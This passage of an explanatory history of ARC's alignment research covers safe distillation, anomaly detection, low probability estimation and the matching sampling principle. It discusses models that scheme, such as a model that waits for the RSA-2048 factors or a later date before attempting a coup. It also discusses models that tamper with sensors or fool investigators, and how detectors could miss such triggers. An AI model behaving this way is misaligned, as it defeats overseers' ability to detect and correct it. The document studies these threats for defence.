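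After that day, $f$ receives two 20-digit numbers and outputs 0. Running $s$ would take more than a billion billion additions. But the trace of $f$ shows that the date check came out positive, and it also contains the product. The part of $\Pi$ about multiplication connects that product to $s$, so the estimator can return the right answer even though $f$ did not. If $f$ had skipped the multiplication, its trace would not have contained the answer, but the estimator could still have detected that the reason for $f$ and $s$ to agree no longer applied.

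ARC asked more of safe distillation than of MAD because the trusted model $s$ makes the problem easier. MAD only has to flag $x^*$, whereas safe distillation should also predict what $s$ would have done. An algorithm that could do this would itself be a fast imitation of $s$ that is safer than $f$.

Under this assumption, an anomaly is an input on which $f$ departs from $s$, and the developers only need to find such inputs. If $f$ responds to a new kind of robber in an unfamiliar way but $s$ would have done the same, the input is not an anomaly. Researchers can also grade a detector by running $s$ on a few test cases, even if that takes a long time.

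The assumption also removes a large part of ELK. In the original vault example, the predictor may contain information that no person or trusted model can work out. Here, $s$ can produce every right answer given enough time, and $f$ is only faster. So on ARC's map, safe distillation is available only when there is a formal specification of what the model should reveal, which nobody has for "the diamond is in the room". Deception remains a threat, since $f$ could match $s$ perfectly in training and then depart from it on an input where running $s$ is impractical.

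When each input has only one acceptable answer, safe distillation is a special case of the slow-detector problem, because running $s$ and comparing its answer with $f$'s is a slow but reliable check. A catastrophe detector is more flexible for tasks such as engineering design, where many answers may be safe.

A general solution to MAD should also work in the easier setting where a trusted $s$ exists, so ARC regarded safe distillation as necessary for solving MAD.

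## 2025: A former researcher's case that the simpler problems do not reach the goal

Matolcsi left ARC in January 2025, having come to doubt that its plan could work, and later that year published three posts about obstacles to the plan, covering explanations, MAD and LPE. ARC supported the writing, although much of it was negative, and recommended the posts to readers who wanted to understand the objections to its plan.

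Matolcsi volunteered to explain the plan to outsiders while still working at ARC, but kept putting it off for lack of a version that would sound right to Christiano and Xu. Matolcsi therefore warned that the posts might misrepresent some of their views. If a full-time researcher could not restate parts of the plan after a year, those parts were probably still vague.

According to Matolcsi, people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success. Matolcsi gave it about 0%, but admitted that this was partly a way to settle whether to leave ARC, because with so much at stake any higher number would have been a reason to stay. Christiano, who left ARC in 2024 and returned as executive director in 2026, put the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10% in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026).

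### Whether every fact has a short explanation

ARC's plan depends on the no-coincidence principle, which Matolcsi found dubious even in pure mathematics. ARC staff had gone through many famous theorems and nearly always found a heuristic argument that seemed about as simple as the theorem. They disagreed about a few, including the Basel problem, the surprising result that $1+1/4+1/9+\cdots=\pi^2/6$.

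The Hadamard conjecture worried Matolcsi more. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and $-1$s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. The conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but nobody at ARC could find a simple reason for it.

The presumption of independence actually points the other way. There are $2^{400}$ ways to fill a 20-by-20 grid, which has 190 pairs of rows. Two random rows of length 20 agree in exactly half their positions with probability 0.176, so the expected number of Hadamard matrices of this size is about

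$$2^{400}\times 0.176^{190}\approx 10^{-23}.$$

Yet Jacques Hadamard constructed such a matrix in 1893. Algebraic constructions explain why many particular sizes work, but ARC had no explanation that covered all of them. Matolcsi thought it awkward for an alignment plan to imply that either the conjecture is false, or it is true for a simple reason that everyone has overlooked.

Christiano bases his case for the principle on the history of mathematics and physics. When people simulate billiard balls or count primes, the results often surprise them, but in essentially every case someone has eventually found an analysis that agrees with the experiment. Christiano thought it very likely that neural networks differ only in being far more complicated. The Hadamard conjecture shows that finding an explanation can take more than a century, while ARC needs explanations by the end of a training run.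 The conjecture does not refute his case, however, since nobody has defined how simple an explanation must be.

### Facts that come from outside the network

Even if every mathematical fact has an explanation, a language model also depends on facts about the world. For example, GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama". One could trace this back through the 2008 election to the economic conditions of the time and beyond, but none of that history is in the network. Within the network, the link between the two words is just an empirical regularity from the training data.

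Once ARC allows such facts, it has to limit them. Otherwise, someone could treat a model's behaving well whenever a prompt asks it to as just another regularity in the data. The explanation would then be complete without revealing whether the model was only pretending.

In 2025 ARC hoped to define a score for explanations, rather than draw a sharp line, and let an algorithm improve the score using no more than a fixed share of the computation used for training. The algorithm would accept "Obama follows Barack" almost as an axiom. But if a model behaved well because it wanted power and expected that pretending would help it get power, the algorithm would improve the score by finding those two facts.

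Matolcsi saw no way to build such a score and doubted that one could exist. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. An explanation that derived both from gravity would be better by most standards. But if the score rewards this, the algorithm may use up its resources rediscovering Newton's physics before it reaches the deception. Limiting the explanation to what the model understands does not obviously help. ARC was then studying tiny networks that find the second-largest number in a list, and it makes little sense to ask what such a network understands.

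One defender of the plan replied that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. Nobody tells a language model which facts to memorize, such as a president's name, and which to predict from a pattern, such as how fruit falls. Gradient descent settles this by reducing the loss, and a well-chosen loss for explanations might separate the two in the same way. On this view, since "the model deceives people" is not a brute fact from the standpoint of training, the search for explanations would not treat it as one.

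Someone replied in the same discussion that the comparison leaves out part of the task. Training keeps whatever improves performance, and a preference for simple solutions doesn't rule out a scheming model. A search for explanations would have to uncover the scheming even if that didn't improve its account of the model's performance, yet leave out countless other details that don't improve it either.

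An ARC researcher, apparently Hilton, proposed a more modest target, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. Matolcsi asked for an example of a useful framework that would not need to handle empirical regularities. After talking to colleagues, the researcher conceded that any realistic model that poses an alignment problem will have learned from real data.

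They had found only one possible exception. If a detector network defines a catastrophe, developers could also define the inputs formally, as the output of a generative network fed random numbers. But the generator must learn from real documents, so Matolcsi thought this only moved the problem from one network to another. The ARC researcher did not find the exception compelling either, partly because few real risks have formal definitions. The researcher still thought it easier to settle the form of explanations first, but agreed that ARC should do some work on both problems at once.

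### Christiano's answer in 2026

ARC had been prepared to treat some logical facts as regularities, such as how many pawns a queen is worth, but it had changed its position by the time Christiano replied to Matolcsi's post in 2026. Christiano agreed that the earlier position had been a frightening prospect, because it left no clear reason to treat "the model tells the truth" differently.

ARC now wants to fully explain any behavior that is purely computational, and to learn only facts about the data. Suppose a chess program is 96.2% less likely to beat a certain opponent after losing its queen. ARC's estimator should be able to derive that figure from the programs and the rules of chess, more accurately than someone could measure it by playing games.

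The estimator also has a new form, $G_m(X\mid\pi)$, where $m$ is the amount of computation it may use. The advice $\pi$ can be empty for a network with random weights. For a trained network, $\pi$ describes the structure that training produced, and ARC hopes that a trillion-parameter network will need a $\pi$ of roughly a trillion parameters. A very specific question may need extra advice, up to about as many bits as it takes to state the question.

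Under this plan, ARC no longer has to choose which of the model's behaviors to explain, because $\pi$ describes the model as a whole. $\pi$ leaves out details that follow no pattern, and the estimator captures more of them as $m$ grows. ARC still has to choose which facts about the data to learn. It would like to learn roughly the facts the model has learned, by keeping whatever helps predict the model's loss. Presumably it could then record that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without deriving either from gravity.

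In the "Barack" example, the weights explain why GPT-2 outputs "Obama". That word is usually right because "Obama" usually follows "Barack" in the training text. ARC would derive the output from the weights and take this fact about the text as given.

Christiano argued separately that a deceptive model's good behavior would not pass as a fact about the data. "Obama follows Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny share of a model's parameters. "Model $M$ always behaves well on these inputs" is about as complicated as $M$ itself, because stating it requires describing $M$. Someone could in principle have built the dataset by discarding every input on which $M$ misbehaves. But no sensible learning method would settle on that hypothesis when simpler facts about the inputs, combined with an analysis of $M$, explain the same behavior.

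Simple facts can still matter for safety. For example, the training data may contain no document dated later than 2026, and a deceptive model's good behavior may depend on that fact. ARC would want that fact in the explanation, because an estimator could then calculate what happens when the date changes.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer explains why sampling is an acceptable way to learn about the data but not about the model. Gradient descent has optimized the model's parameters to look good to its trainers, and possibly to fool them. Nothing has optimized the natural world in this way, although someone may have poisoned the data. This reasoning is weaker for text written by other AI systems, since a model of that text may also have to account for what those systems were trying to do.

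Winer's simplest case is an input $x$ that follows a normal distribution with known variance but unknown mean. ARC would use samples to estimate the mean, then calculate the model's average output from it. Suppose the true mean is 0, the variance is 1, and the model fails when $x$ is above 3, which happens with probability 0.135%. With 10,000 samples, counting failures gives an estimate that is typically off by 27%. Estimating the mean and calculating the failure rate from it reduces the typical error to about 3%.

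The gain depends on knowing that the distribution is normal. If the real distribution has heavier tails, the estimate can be far too low, as it was when Wu and Hilton modeled logits with a normal distribution. The distribution of real prompts has no known formula. Winer acknowledges that ARC has spent very little time on these problems.

Christiano also acknowledged that the new position makes the plan look much more ambitious and moves more of its difficulty to the early steps. By then, Matolcsi was no longer following the work closely enough to debate the answer.

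### Tools, people and other agents

Matolcsi raised a related problem in his posts about models that use tools. If a model solves problems by running code, an explanation of its success has to include why the Python interpreter works. If the model searches the web or talks to people, the explanation also depends on what is on the web or what people are like. ARC answered in 2025 that the explanation should contain as much information about these things as the model does. Matolcsi could not see how to reconcile this with ARC's aim of explaining the model's actual success, rather than its beliefs about its success.

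Christiano replied that the explanation would include learned facts about the environment, such as "the calculator returns the right answer when I type in an expression". ARC would represent these facts with the same flexible methods as machine learning, and judge them by how well they predict the quantities that matter to the model's success. His reply settles what ARC is trying to explain, but not how much the learned facts may assume about other people and machines.

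People often explain events by someone's goals. A shopper who knows nothing about the supply chain still expects to find food in a shop, because competent employees have the job of stocking the shelves. Any short explanation of a world full of agents will include steps like this. But "the AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains a picture of the diamond equally well whether the AI has kept the diamond safe or tampered with the cameras. The same problem comes up one step later if the AI hires people or builds another AI to guard the vault, and Matolcsi did not know which goal-based explanations ARC would rule out.

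Christiano agreed that if an AI builds a successor, neither the operators nor the first AI may know whether the successor is aligned. ARC hopes to develop alignment methods that both human and AI researchers could use, but it does not promise that every later system will be safe. That is a reasonable limit on ARC's responsibility, but it doesn't help an owner whose AI protects the diamond by hiring people the owner can't check.

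### New defenses and half-finished tampering

The original plan in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* was to learn why the diamond normally appears safe on camera and flag any case where it appears safe for a different reason. Matolcsi asked what would happen if a robber sent a swarm of nanobots to carry off the diamond, and the AI built its own swarm to shoot them down, so the diamond fell back into place. None of the trusted cases involved nanobots. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that a detector could count this defense as the normal reason and still flag tampering.

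Others at ARC agreed that MAD would raise some false alarms of this kind. Matolcsi expected them to occur constantly, perhaps whenever a robber brought an unfamiliar drill, while the others expected them only for more outlandish events. Without an algorithm to try, Matolcsi was not sure that this disagreement had a definite meaning.

A person could check a false alarm about a drill and dismiss it. The nanobot battle is harder because the reviewer might not understand either swarm. Plans that people can't evaluate were the reason for working on ELK. A detector that flagged every such plan would be safe but would prevent the AI from using the abilities that made it valuable.

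ARC's response built on its earlier idea of comparing two sensors. Half-finished tampering tends to make the sensors disagree, because the AI may have faked one but not yet the other. If the AI only half-finishes a defense, the defense may fail, but then all the sensors should show that the diamond is gone. If developers could predict the effects of carrying out only part of the AI's plan, they could reject any plan with a part that would make the sensors disagree.

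The first two rows of the table show this test working on the camera, scale and levers in ARC's earlier example. The other two rows are based on Matolcsi's objections.

| The AI's plan | If part of the plan is missing | Sensors disagree? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the wall | The robber takes the diamond, and both sensors show it | No | Correctly accepted |
| Fake both readings | The camera shows a diamond, but the scale does not | Yes | Correctly rejected |
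| Hire someone to fake both readings | Nobody does the job, and both sensors show the theft | No | Tampering missed |
| Guard the diamond and both sensors from a robber who also fakes readings | The robber takes the diamond and fakes only the unguarded sensor | Yes | False alarm |

ARC acknowledged the problem in the last row but had no solution. Checking every part of a long plan would also take too long, since a plan with 40 actions has about a trillion possible parts. Matolcsi expected that an efficient search could solve this second problem.

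In the case of the hired helper, Matolcsi understood that ARC wanted to delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation might include one statement that the helper will fake the camera and another that the helper will fake the scale, and deleting either would make the sensors disagree. But it might say only that the helper is competent and wants both sensors to show a diamond, in which case there is no separate statement about each sensor to delete. Explanations of an honest defense also contain statements such as "gravity is constant", and Matolcsi had no idea whether the sensors would agree if that statement were deleted. Matolcsi suspected that ARC might have a better version of the proposal than the one in the post.

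Matolcsi also questioned the idea's connection to heuristic arguments. If an AI wrote its plans in English, developers could delete sentences and run a predictor on the rest. If the plans were in a form that people can't read, developers could make random deletions or add noise to the model's activations. Matolcsi considered these experiments very promising, and they need no theory of explanation. The sensor proposal might therefore produce something useful even if ARC's plan fails, without bringing that plan closer to success.

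ARC has not made the proposal more precise since then. Winer lists MAD as an optional part of the plan, says work on it is mostly on hold, and writes, "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work". According to Winer, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, though some at ARC remain optimistic. *Returning to ARC* also postpones the problem, because Christiano thinks that finding explanations at all is probably the main bottleneck.

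### A schemer with only one reason

ARC also wanted MAD to catch a deceptive model at the moment it turned on its operators. Matolcsi pointed out that the model might be acting for the same reason as always. It behaves well in training because that will help it gain power later, and it attempts a coup when that serves the same goal. A broad definition of "the usual reason" would cover both the good behavior and the coup, while a narrow one would raise false alarms about every new situation. The model might also have committed small acts of sabotage during training without anyone noticing, which would make sabotage part of its normal behavior.

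Christiano answered a similar objection from Varma in 2022 by replacing the model's decision about betrayal with the constant "tell the truth". But Matolcsi questions whether ARC can permit this replacement without also permitting the ones that make a detector flag every new input, and no published rule does this.

The discussion of *Returning to ARC* contains a different answer, which does not depend on comparing reasons. Christiano would use the estimator to estimate the probability that an investigation of the incident would find something horribly wrong. A good explanation has to include any effect a takeover attempt has on the outcome, so the estimate should jump when the attempt begins, even though the estimator would never report that the model was "trying" to take over.

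This avoids Matolcsi's dilemma for any takeover that an investigation would reveal, but a model that could also deceive the investigators might keep the estimate low. Christiano suggested asking what the investigators would find if they shut down all AI systems and investigated at the most damaging moment, but he did not consider this completely safe either. For a model that can fool any investigation, ARC would again need to define the difference between a diamond and evidence of a diamond, which is the original ELK problem.

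### Chess and safe distillation

Safe distillation was meant to avoid that definition by giving developers a slow model they could trust. Matolcsi thought it might be just as hard as the general problem, and illustrated why with chess. In the example, the fast model is a strong chess network and the slow model is minimax, an algorithm that works out every possible continuation and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. Minimax plays perfectly but takes exponential time, so nobody can run it from the opening position.

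The network and minimax will often choose the same move, and ARC needs to explain why to detect when the network plays badly on purpose. Matolcsi had understood the plan as a search for parts of the two systems that play the same role, and could not imagine what part of a neural network would match a part of minimax. Chess is an extreme case, but the problem also arises when the fast model answers in a single pass and the slow one writes out a long chain of reasoning. If the models also use search engines or consult people, the explanation has to include empirical regularities again, even though the slow model defines every right answer.

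The multiplication example in the previous section avoided this difficulty because there is a short proof that long multiplication and repeated addition agree. Nobody has a comparable argument relating a chess network to perfect play.

When someone asked what success would look like for a chess program, Christiano said an explanation should let people estimate how often the program beats a given opponent from a given position, using less computation than playing the games would take. If the program stopped trying to win in certain positions, its estimated chance of winning from them would fall. The explanation could connect the network to the rules of chess through statistics, without matching parts. For example, an extra queen might raise both the network's evaluation of a position and the chance of winning from it.

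That may be a better route than the one Matolcsi rejected, but ARC has not tried it on chess. The route would start with random play, estimating White's chance of winning from a given position more accurately than sampling games does. ARC thought this was probably very tractable. It guessed that explaining why a small evaluation network's scores predict the winner would be roughly half as hard as explaining a language model. Neither result would be about minimax. An endgame with few pieces would test Matolcsi's objection more directly, because computers have already worked out perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces.

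### Rare events in the world

Low probability estimation needs a distribution of inputs, though it doesn't need a notion of a normal reason. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* takes that distribution as given in its formal definition. Matolcsi examined two ways to supply it.

Developers might use the distribution of inputs that the model will really receive. Suppose the model causes a catastrophe only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two out of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the three are independent, they occur together with probability

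$$\left(\frac{2}{10{,}000}\right)^3=8\times 10^{-12}.$$

But prompts with one of these properties may be more likely to have the others. If a prompt with the first property has a 10% chance of having the second, and a prompt with both has a 10% chance of having the third, the true rate of prompts with all three is two in a million. This is 250,000 times higher than the estimate, but 10,000 samples would still probably contain no such prompt.

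The correlation is a fact about the people writing the prompts, so even a perfect analysis of the network could miss it. ARC's position was that an estimate only has to reflect information in the model's weights, so the explanation should include the correlation if the weights encode it. Matolcsi found this reasonable for catching a scheming model but not for predicting accidents. A chatbot's operators would want to know how often users will provoke it into hostility, as some did with the "Sydney" persona of Microsoft's Bing in 2023, but its weights may not contain that information.

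Christiano's plan to learn facts about the data would help where the samples contain evidence of the correlation, but samples with only two examples of each property contain very little. Any method would need further assumptions about how people write, and its estimate could be no more reliable than those assumptions.

Matolcsi doubted that LPE would work even on a distribution that developers fully understand. One example is estimating how likely ChatGPT is, when given ten random dictionary words, to write at least 100 words that end in a threat to kill the user. A story could drift toward that ending in so many unlikely ways that Matolcsi could not see how anyone would add up their probabilities. Matolcsi also cited the 2024 experiments as a negative result for ARC's methods, though Parulekar and Liu's later rescoring weakens that evidence.

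ARC usually replied that it did not need an accurate probability, only one as good as the model's own, or as good as what gradient descent "knows". After a year at ARC, Matolcsi still could not explain what this meant. If a scheming model has estimated how likely its signal is to appear, developers would want that estimate. But extracting a belief that a model is hiding is the ELK problem again, and adding up rare outcomes over a distribution doesn't obviously help with it.

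### Constructed inputs and the RSA-2048 trigger

Developers could also construct a distribution for testing and use the estimate as a training signal rather than as a measure of real-world risk. An attacker, human or AI, would look for distributions on which the estimated chance of catastrophe is high, and training would lower those estimates. Matolcsi thought a simple version of this might be a useful improvement on adversarial training.

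The full version requires much more of the attacker, who must describe a whole distribution of realistic inputs and guess that the model might misbehave on some of them, without being able to identify one. The estimates must also be very reliable, because training would reward any change that lowered them, including one that made them wrong without reducing the danger.

Hilton's example of a model that waits for 2032 shows that an attacker can sometimes succeed, because testers know roughly what the missing information looks like and can fill it in at random.

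Matolcsi's counterexample, which originated with Christiano, is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody knew how to factor. The model can check proposed factors by multiplying them. People will presumably factor the number once they have enough computing power, and the model will then attempt a coup. Until then, if a tester guesses random primes of the right length, each guess has roughly a one in $10^{305}$ chance of finding the trigger.

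Even a perfect estimate of that tiny probability would be useless for training. If the model's ordinary mistakes contributed even $10^{-40}$ to the estimated risk, removing the trigger would change the total by about one part in $10^{265}$, which is too little for training to remove the trigger in practice. The ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi counted this among the biggest objections, along with false alarms in MAD and the whole subject of empirical regularities.

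ARC acknowledged that it would need a more sophisticated form of LPE, but Matolcsi knew of no proposal for one. Christiano has since said that ARC wants a loss function that covers situations developers cannot produce in the laboratory. For instance, an estimator that doesn't know the factors might assume that the model's check has succeeded and work out what the model would do next. ARC would then have to specify which internal checks the estimator should assume have succeeded, and what to conclude when a harmless model also behaves strangely under an impossible assumption, but it has published no method for either.

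### Whether the simpler problems stay faithful to the goal

The RSA-2048 example shows an essential difficulty that LPE on a constructed distribution leaves out. A deceptive model can choose a trigger that testers can't generate, so it would still look safe even if the simpler problem were solved perfectly. ARC's backdoor game leaves out the same difficulty because it draws the trigger at random. An estimator could still catch models with less obscure triggers, which may be most of the deceptive models that training produces, but this would not meet ARC's worst-case standard.

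Safe distillation and slow catastrophe detectors also leave out something essential, because they assume a definition of the right answer that the vault's owner doesn't have. ARC knew this and used them mainly for practice. Matolcsi's chess example suggests that the practice problem may be no easier. ARC hasn't shown how to explain the agreement between a fast model and a very different slow one, so the question remains unsettled.

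ARC has postponed the problem of empirical regularities. Explaining a small network that performs an exact task, such as finding the second-largest number in a list, does not require explaining any real-world data. Matolcsi feared that working on such networks would let ARC avoid the questions it was most likely to fail to answer, but he also said that a single method that explained several networks doing different tasks would be extremely impressive and a reason for hope. Christiano's answer gives ARC a specific problem to return to, and it makes sense to work out how to explain a computation before adding unknown data. Success on exact tasks would still not show that the method works on a language model.

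The dispute over MAD is whether any usable boundary separates normal from abnormal reasons. Matolcsi's cases don't prove that there isn't one, and ARC has no definition precise enough to test them against. Now that ARC has made MAD optional, less depends on the answer, but ARC has also given up, for now, its most direct approach to tampering that no investigation would uncover.

All of these problems depend on finding explanations, and ARC had already said in 2022 that this was probably the main risk. A reader of ARC's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* objected that no result yet justified putting heuristic explanations at the base of the diagram. Christiano thought there was a less than 50% chance that finding them is tractable, but that ARC was now making a specific bet that could be wrong. If it was, Christiano saw a significant chance that ARC would find out within six to twelve months.

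## 2025: Beating random sampling becomes the goal

By the end of 2024 ARC had several lists of properties that a good explanation should have, but no standard for when an estimate was good enough. Surprise accounting could rank two explanations of the same circuit, but according to Hilton, ARC was always confused about why alignment would require the property it measured. In 2025 ARC chose a target that people can check by proof or experiment: for the same amount of computation, an estimate deduced from a network's structure should be at least as accurate as the average of random samples. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman wrote that this change led to most of the fastest progress Neyman had seen at ARC since 2022.

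The target comes from a simple plan for adversarial training. One program adjusts a distribution $D$ of inputs to raise the probability that a catastrophe detector $C$ flags the output of a model $M$, while the developers train $M$ to lower that probability. The plan's weaknesses are that $M$ might learn to fool $C$ and that the probability may be too small to measure by sampling.

ARC largely set the first weakness aside. It hoped to add an anomaly detector $A$ that returns 1 when $C$ approves an output for an unusual reason, and to train $M$ to minimize the average of $\max\{C(M(x)),A(x)\}$. In 2025, ARC worked on the second weakness.

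Suppose $C$ flags an output only if three conditions all hold. Each holds on one input in a million, and we know from the structure of $M$ and $D$ that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then $(10^{-6})^3=10^{-18}$, so random sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to find one. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each rate separately with about a million runs and multiply the results, which takes about three million runs in total.

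Three million runs give only a very rough answer, because each condition occurs on average once in its million runs. With ten million runs per condition, the final estimate would typically be off by a little over half the true value, which is still very good for such a small probability. The gain over random sampling comes entirely from knowing that the conditions are independent. ARC expects the structure in real networks to be far more complicated, so an algorithm, rather than a person, would have to read the explanation.

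### A first version of the principle

ARC calls its conjecture the matching sampling principle (MSP). Let $M_\theta$ be a network with architecture $M$ and parameters $\theta$ that takes $n$ random bits and returns a number. This network now includes the catastrophe detector and anything needed to turn random bits into realistic inputs, such as a generative model that produces pictures of animals.

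An estimator $G_M$ receives the parameters, an explanation $\pi$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The tolerance sets the computation budget, which is equivalent to $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network. If $\varepsilon=0.01$, the estimator has to compete with 10,000 random samples.

In its first version, the MSP claims that every architecture has an estimator, and every choice of $\theta$ has an explanation no longer than a constant times the length of $\theta$, such that for every $\varepsilon$:

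- the estimator runs in time $O\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\text{Time}(M_\theta)\right)$;
- its error satisfies $\big(G_M(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2\le\varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$;
- it is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the second condition is the expected squared error of an average of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The $O$ in the first condition allows the estimator to take a constant factor longer than sampling. A method that took 100 times as long at every budget would still qualify, so proving that a method meets the conditions does not guarantee that it is faster in practice.

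ARC wants $\pi$ to be short because it hopes to learn the explanation alongside the network with a similar amount of compute. It also thinks that an object with much more structure than its size allows would be an outrageous coincidence.

Random sampling satisfies the first two conditions of the MSP on average, so the conjecture would be almost trivial without the third. The conjecture therefore depends on the word "mechanistic", which has no formal definition.

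### What counts as mechanistic

ARC explains the word with an example. Suppose a simple heuristic argument suggests that a network's average output is 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator must return

$$\frac{100}{2^n},$$

because it has found 100 ones among $2^n$ possible inputs and has no reason to think that the other inputs resemble them. For $n=100$ this is about $8\times 10^{-29}$.

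If the network outputs 1 on every input, the mechanistic answer is very inaccurate. ARC believes that a short explanation for this behavior would exist, but the estimator may return 1 only after receiving it. Someone who samples the network can infer that there is some reason for the ones without finding out what it is.

Hilton describes this as the difference between deductive and inductive reasoning. A method can generalize from one example to another only if it identifies why they should be alike. Hilton says ARC can confidently classify most methods and has few borderline cases left, but has no definition that would let outsiders do the same. Until there is one, nobody can prove or refute the general MSP, although ARC can still prove results about particular algorithms that clearly qualify.

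In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer applies the same rule to a network's parts. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator must not assume that they are correlated in general. The rule excludes EleutherAI's detectors and Quadratic Logit Decomposition because both rely on measured activations.

The strictness makes sense if a model may be deceptive. Winer's idea is to break such a model into simple pieces that cannot combine to produce deception. A single neuron cannot be deceptive, but analyzing neurons one at a time would miss deception that comes from their interactions. Many of ARC's algorithms therefore write an estimate as a sum of terms that, as far as anyone can tell, are uncorrelated.

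A mechanistic estimator may still use random numbers, as Winer shows with an example from number theory. The Liouville function, $\lambda(i)$, is 1 when the whole number $i$ has an even number of prime factors, counted with repeats, and $-1$ when it has an odd number. The problem is to estimate its average over the whole numbers from 1 to $2^{30}$.

If we presume that $\lambda$ is 1 half the time and that its values at different numbers are unrelated, the estimate starts at 0, and checking a number $i$ changes it by only $\lambda(i)/2^{30}$. The first eight values add up to $-2$. Treating them as a representative sample would give an estimated average of $-1/4$, while the mechanistic estimate is $-2/2^{30}$, or about minus two billionths. The estimator could also pick its eight numbers at random, as long as it divides the sum of their values by $2^{30}$ instead of 8.

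The mechanistic estimate is also much better here. If the values behave like coin flips, their true average is typically about $1/2^{15}$, or 0.00003, away from 0. A sampler would need about a billion samples, as many as there are numbers, to get that close.

Winer noted that mathematicians had proved the first presumption but not the second, which would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis implies that sums of $\lambda$ grow hardly faster than sums of coin flips, as the estimate presumes. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, announced a computer-checked proof of the hypothesis in November 2026.

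### Why matching should lead to beating

Sampling works because random inputs are usually representative, whatever the network does. ARC has a different reason for thinking a mechanistic estimator can match sampling. It argues that structure must explain any discrepancy too large to be chance, and that $\pi$ can describe that structure.

Suppose the circuit that outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs, when a simple calculation predicts 50%, has 100 input bits. Different gates may be using the same inputs, in which case $\pi$ can describe the resulting correlations. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to return 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations for no deeper reason. Even then, $\pi$ can indicate that the other 90 bits don't matter, so the estimator can check only combinations of the first 10.

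If the 1,024 outputs look like coin flips, the estimator can assume 50% for every combination it has not checked. The table lists the typical errors in percentage points.

| Runs of the circuit | Random sampling | Mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 512 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,024 | 1.6 | 0 |

The advantage is smallest at 512 runs, where the mechanistic error is half the sampling error. At budgets like this, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from details that follow no pattern, which both methods can resolve only by brute force. ARC therefore conjectures only that an estimator can match sampling in every case.

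ARC expects mechanistic estimators to do much better than sampling on trained networks. The error of sampling depends only on the variance of the output and the number of samples, so a network with a lot of structure is no easier to sample than one without. A mechanistic estimator can use the structure. If it matches sampling even on networks with little usable structure, it should have a large advantage on trained networks, which have much more, except perhaps when the required accuracy is extreme. This expectation is plausible but is not part of the conjecture.

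Estimates of catastrophic risk depend heavily on that expectation. Suppose the true probability is $10^{-18}$ and the budget is a million runs. The variance is then also about $10^{-18}$, so the MSP allows an error of

$$\sqrt{10^{-6}\times 10^{-18}}=10^{-12},$$

a million times the probability itself. An estimate of zero would be accurate enough to pass. Merely matching sampling is therefore useless for a catastrophe this rare. Developers would need the kind of advantage that the three independent conditions provide.

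### Stopping the explanation from giving the answer

The first version of the MSP has a loophole. The explanation can be just the network's average output, which the estimator then copies. Such an explanation is short and perfectly accurate, but it doesn't describe how the network produces that output.

ARC's repair is to require answers to many questions at once. It splits the network's input into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$. The context might be the first half of a prompt, for example. Someone must write $\pi$ before chance picks $c$, and the estimator must then predict the average output for that particular context. The new error bound is

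$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

The limits on time and length stay the same. If the context has 100 bits, there are $2^{100}$ possible answers, far too many to list in $\pi$. An explanation of how the network works could help with all of them. ARC treats this version as its main statement of the principle.

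The bound covers the average context because accuracy on every context would be too much to require. A context could be a computer program that the network runs, and the estimator would then have to analyze any program without advice about it. But the average error can be small even if the error on a very rare context is large. Developers who worry about a particular kind of trigger would have to include it in the distribution of $x$, where it counts toward the quantity they are estimating.

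This version claims only that a good explanation exists, which is of little use to someone who can't find it. ARC therefore has another version, called "train and explain". A training algorithm $T$ turns a random seed $s$ into parameters $\theta$. The seed contains all the random choices made during training, such as the starting weights and the selection of data at each step. An explaining algorithm $E$ receives the same seed and produces $\pi$, in at most a constant times the time that $T$ takes. Write $\theta_s$ and $\pi_s$ for the parameters and explanation that come from seed $s$, and $\mu_s(c)$ and $\sigma_s^2(c)$ for the mean and variance of the trained network's output in context $c$. The error bound now averages over seeds as well as contexts:

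$$\mathbb{E}_{s,c}\Big[\big(G_M(\theta_s,\pi_s,c,\varepsilon)-\mu_s(c)\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_{s,c}\big[\sigma_s^2(c)\big].$$

Because $E$ can follow every step of training, it can record structure as the network acquires it. If explaining a network takes as much compute as training it, the total compute doubles, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. The main version is a special case where both algorithms have unlimited time, so $T$ can choose the worst possible parameters and $E$ can choose the most helpful explanation.

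Neither version requires the estimator to verify that $\pi$ is true. Suppose training consists of trying many random networks and keeping one whose average output is unusually high by chance. The explaining algorithm can detect that this happened but has no short proof of it, so the estimator has to accept the explanation without proof. ARC accepts this because the error bound already guarantees accuracy on average over training runs. Requiring verifiable explanations would multiply the estimator's running time by the size of $\theta$, which ARC doubts is feasible.

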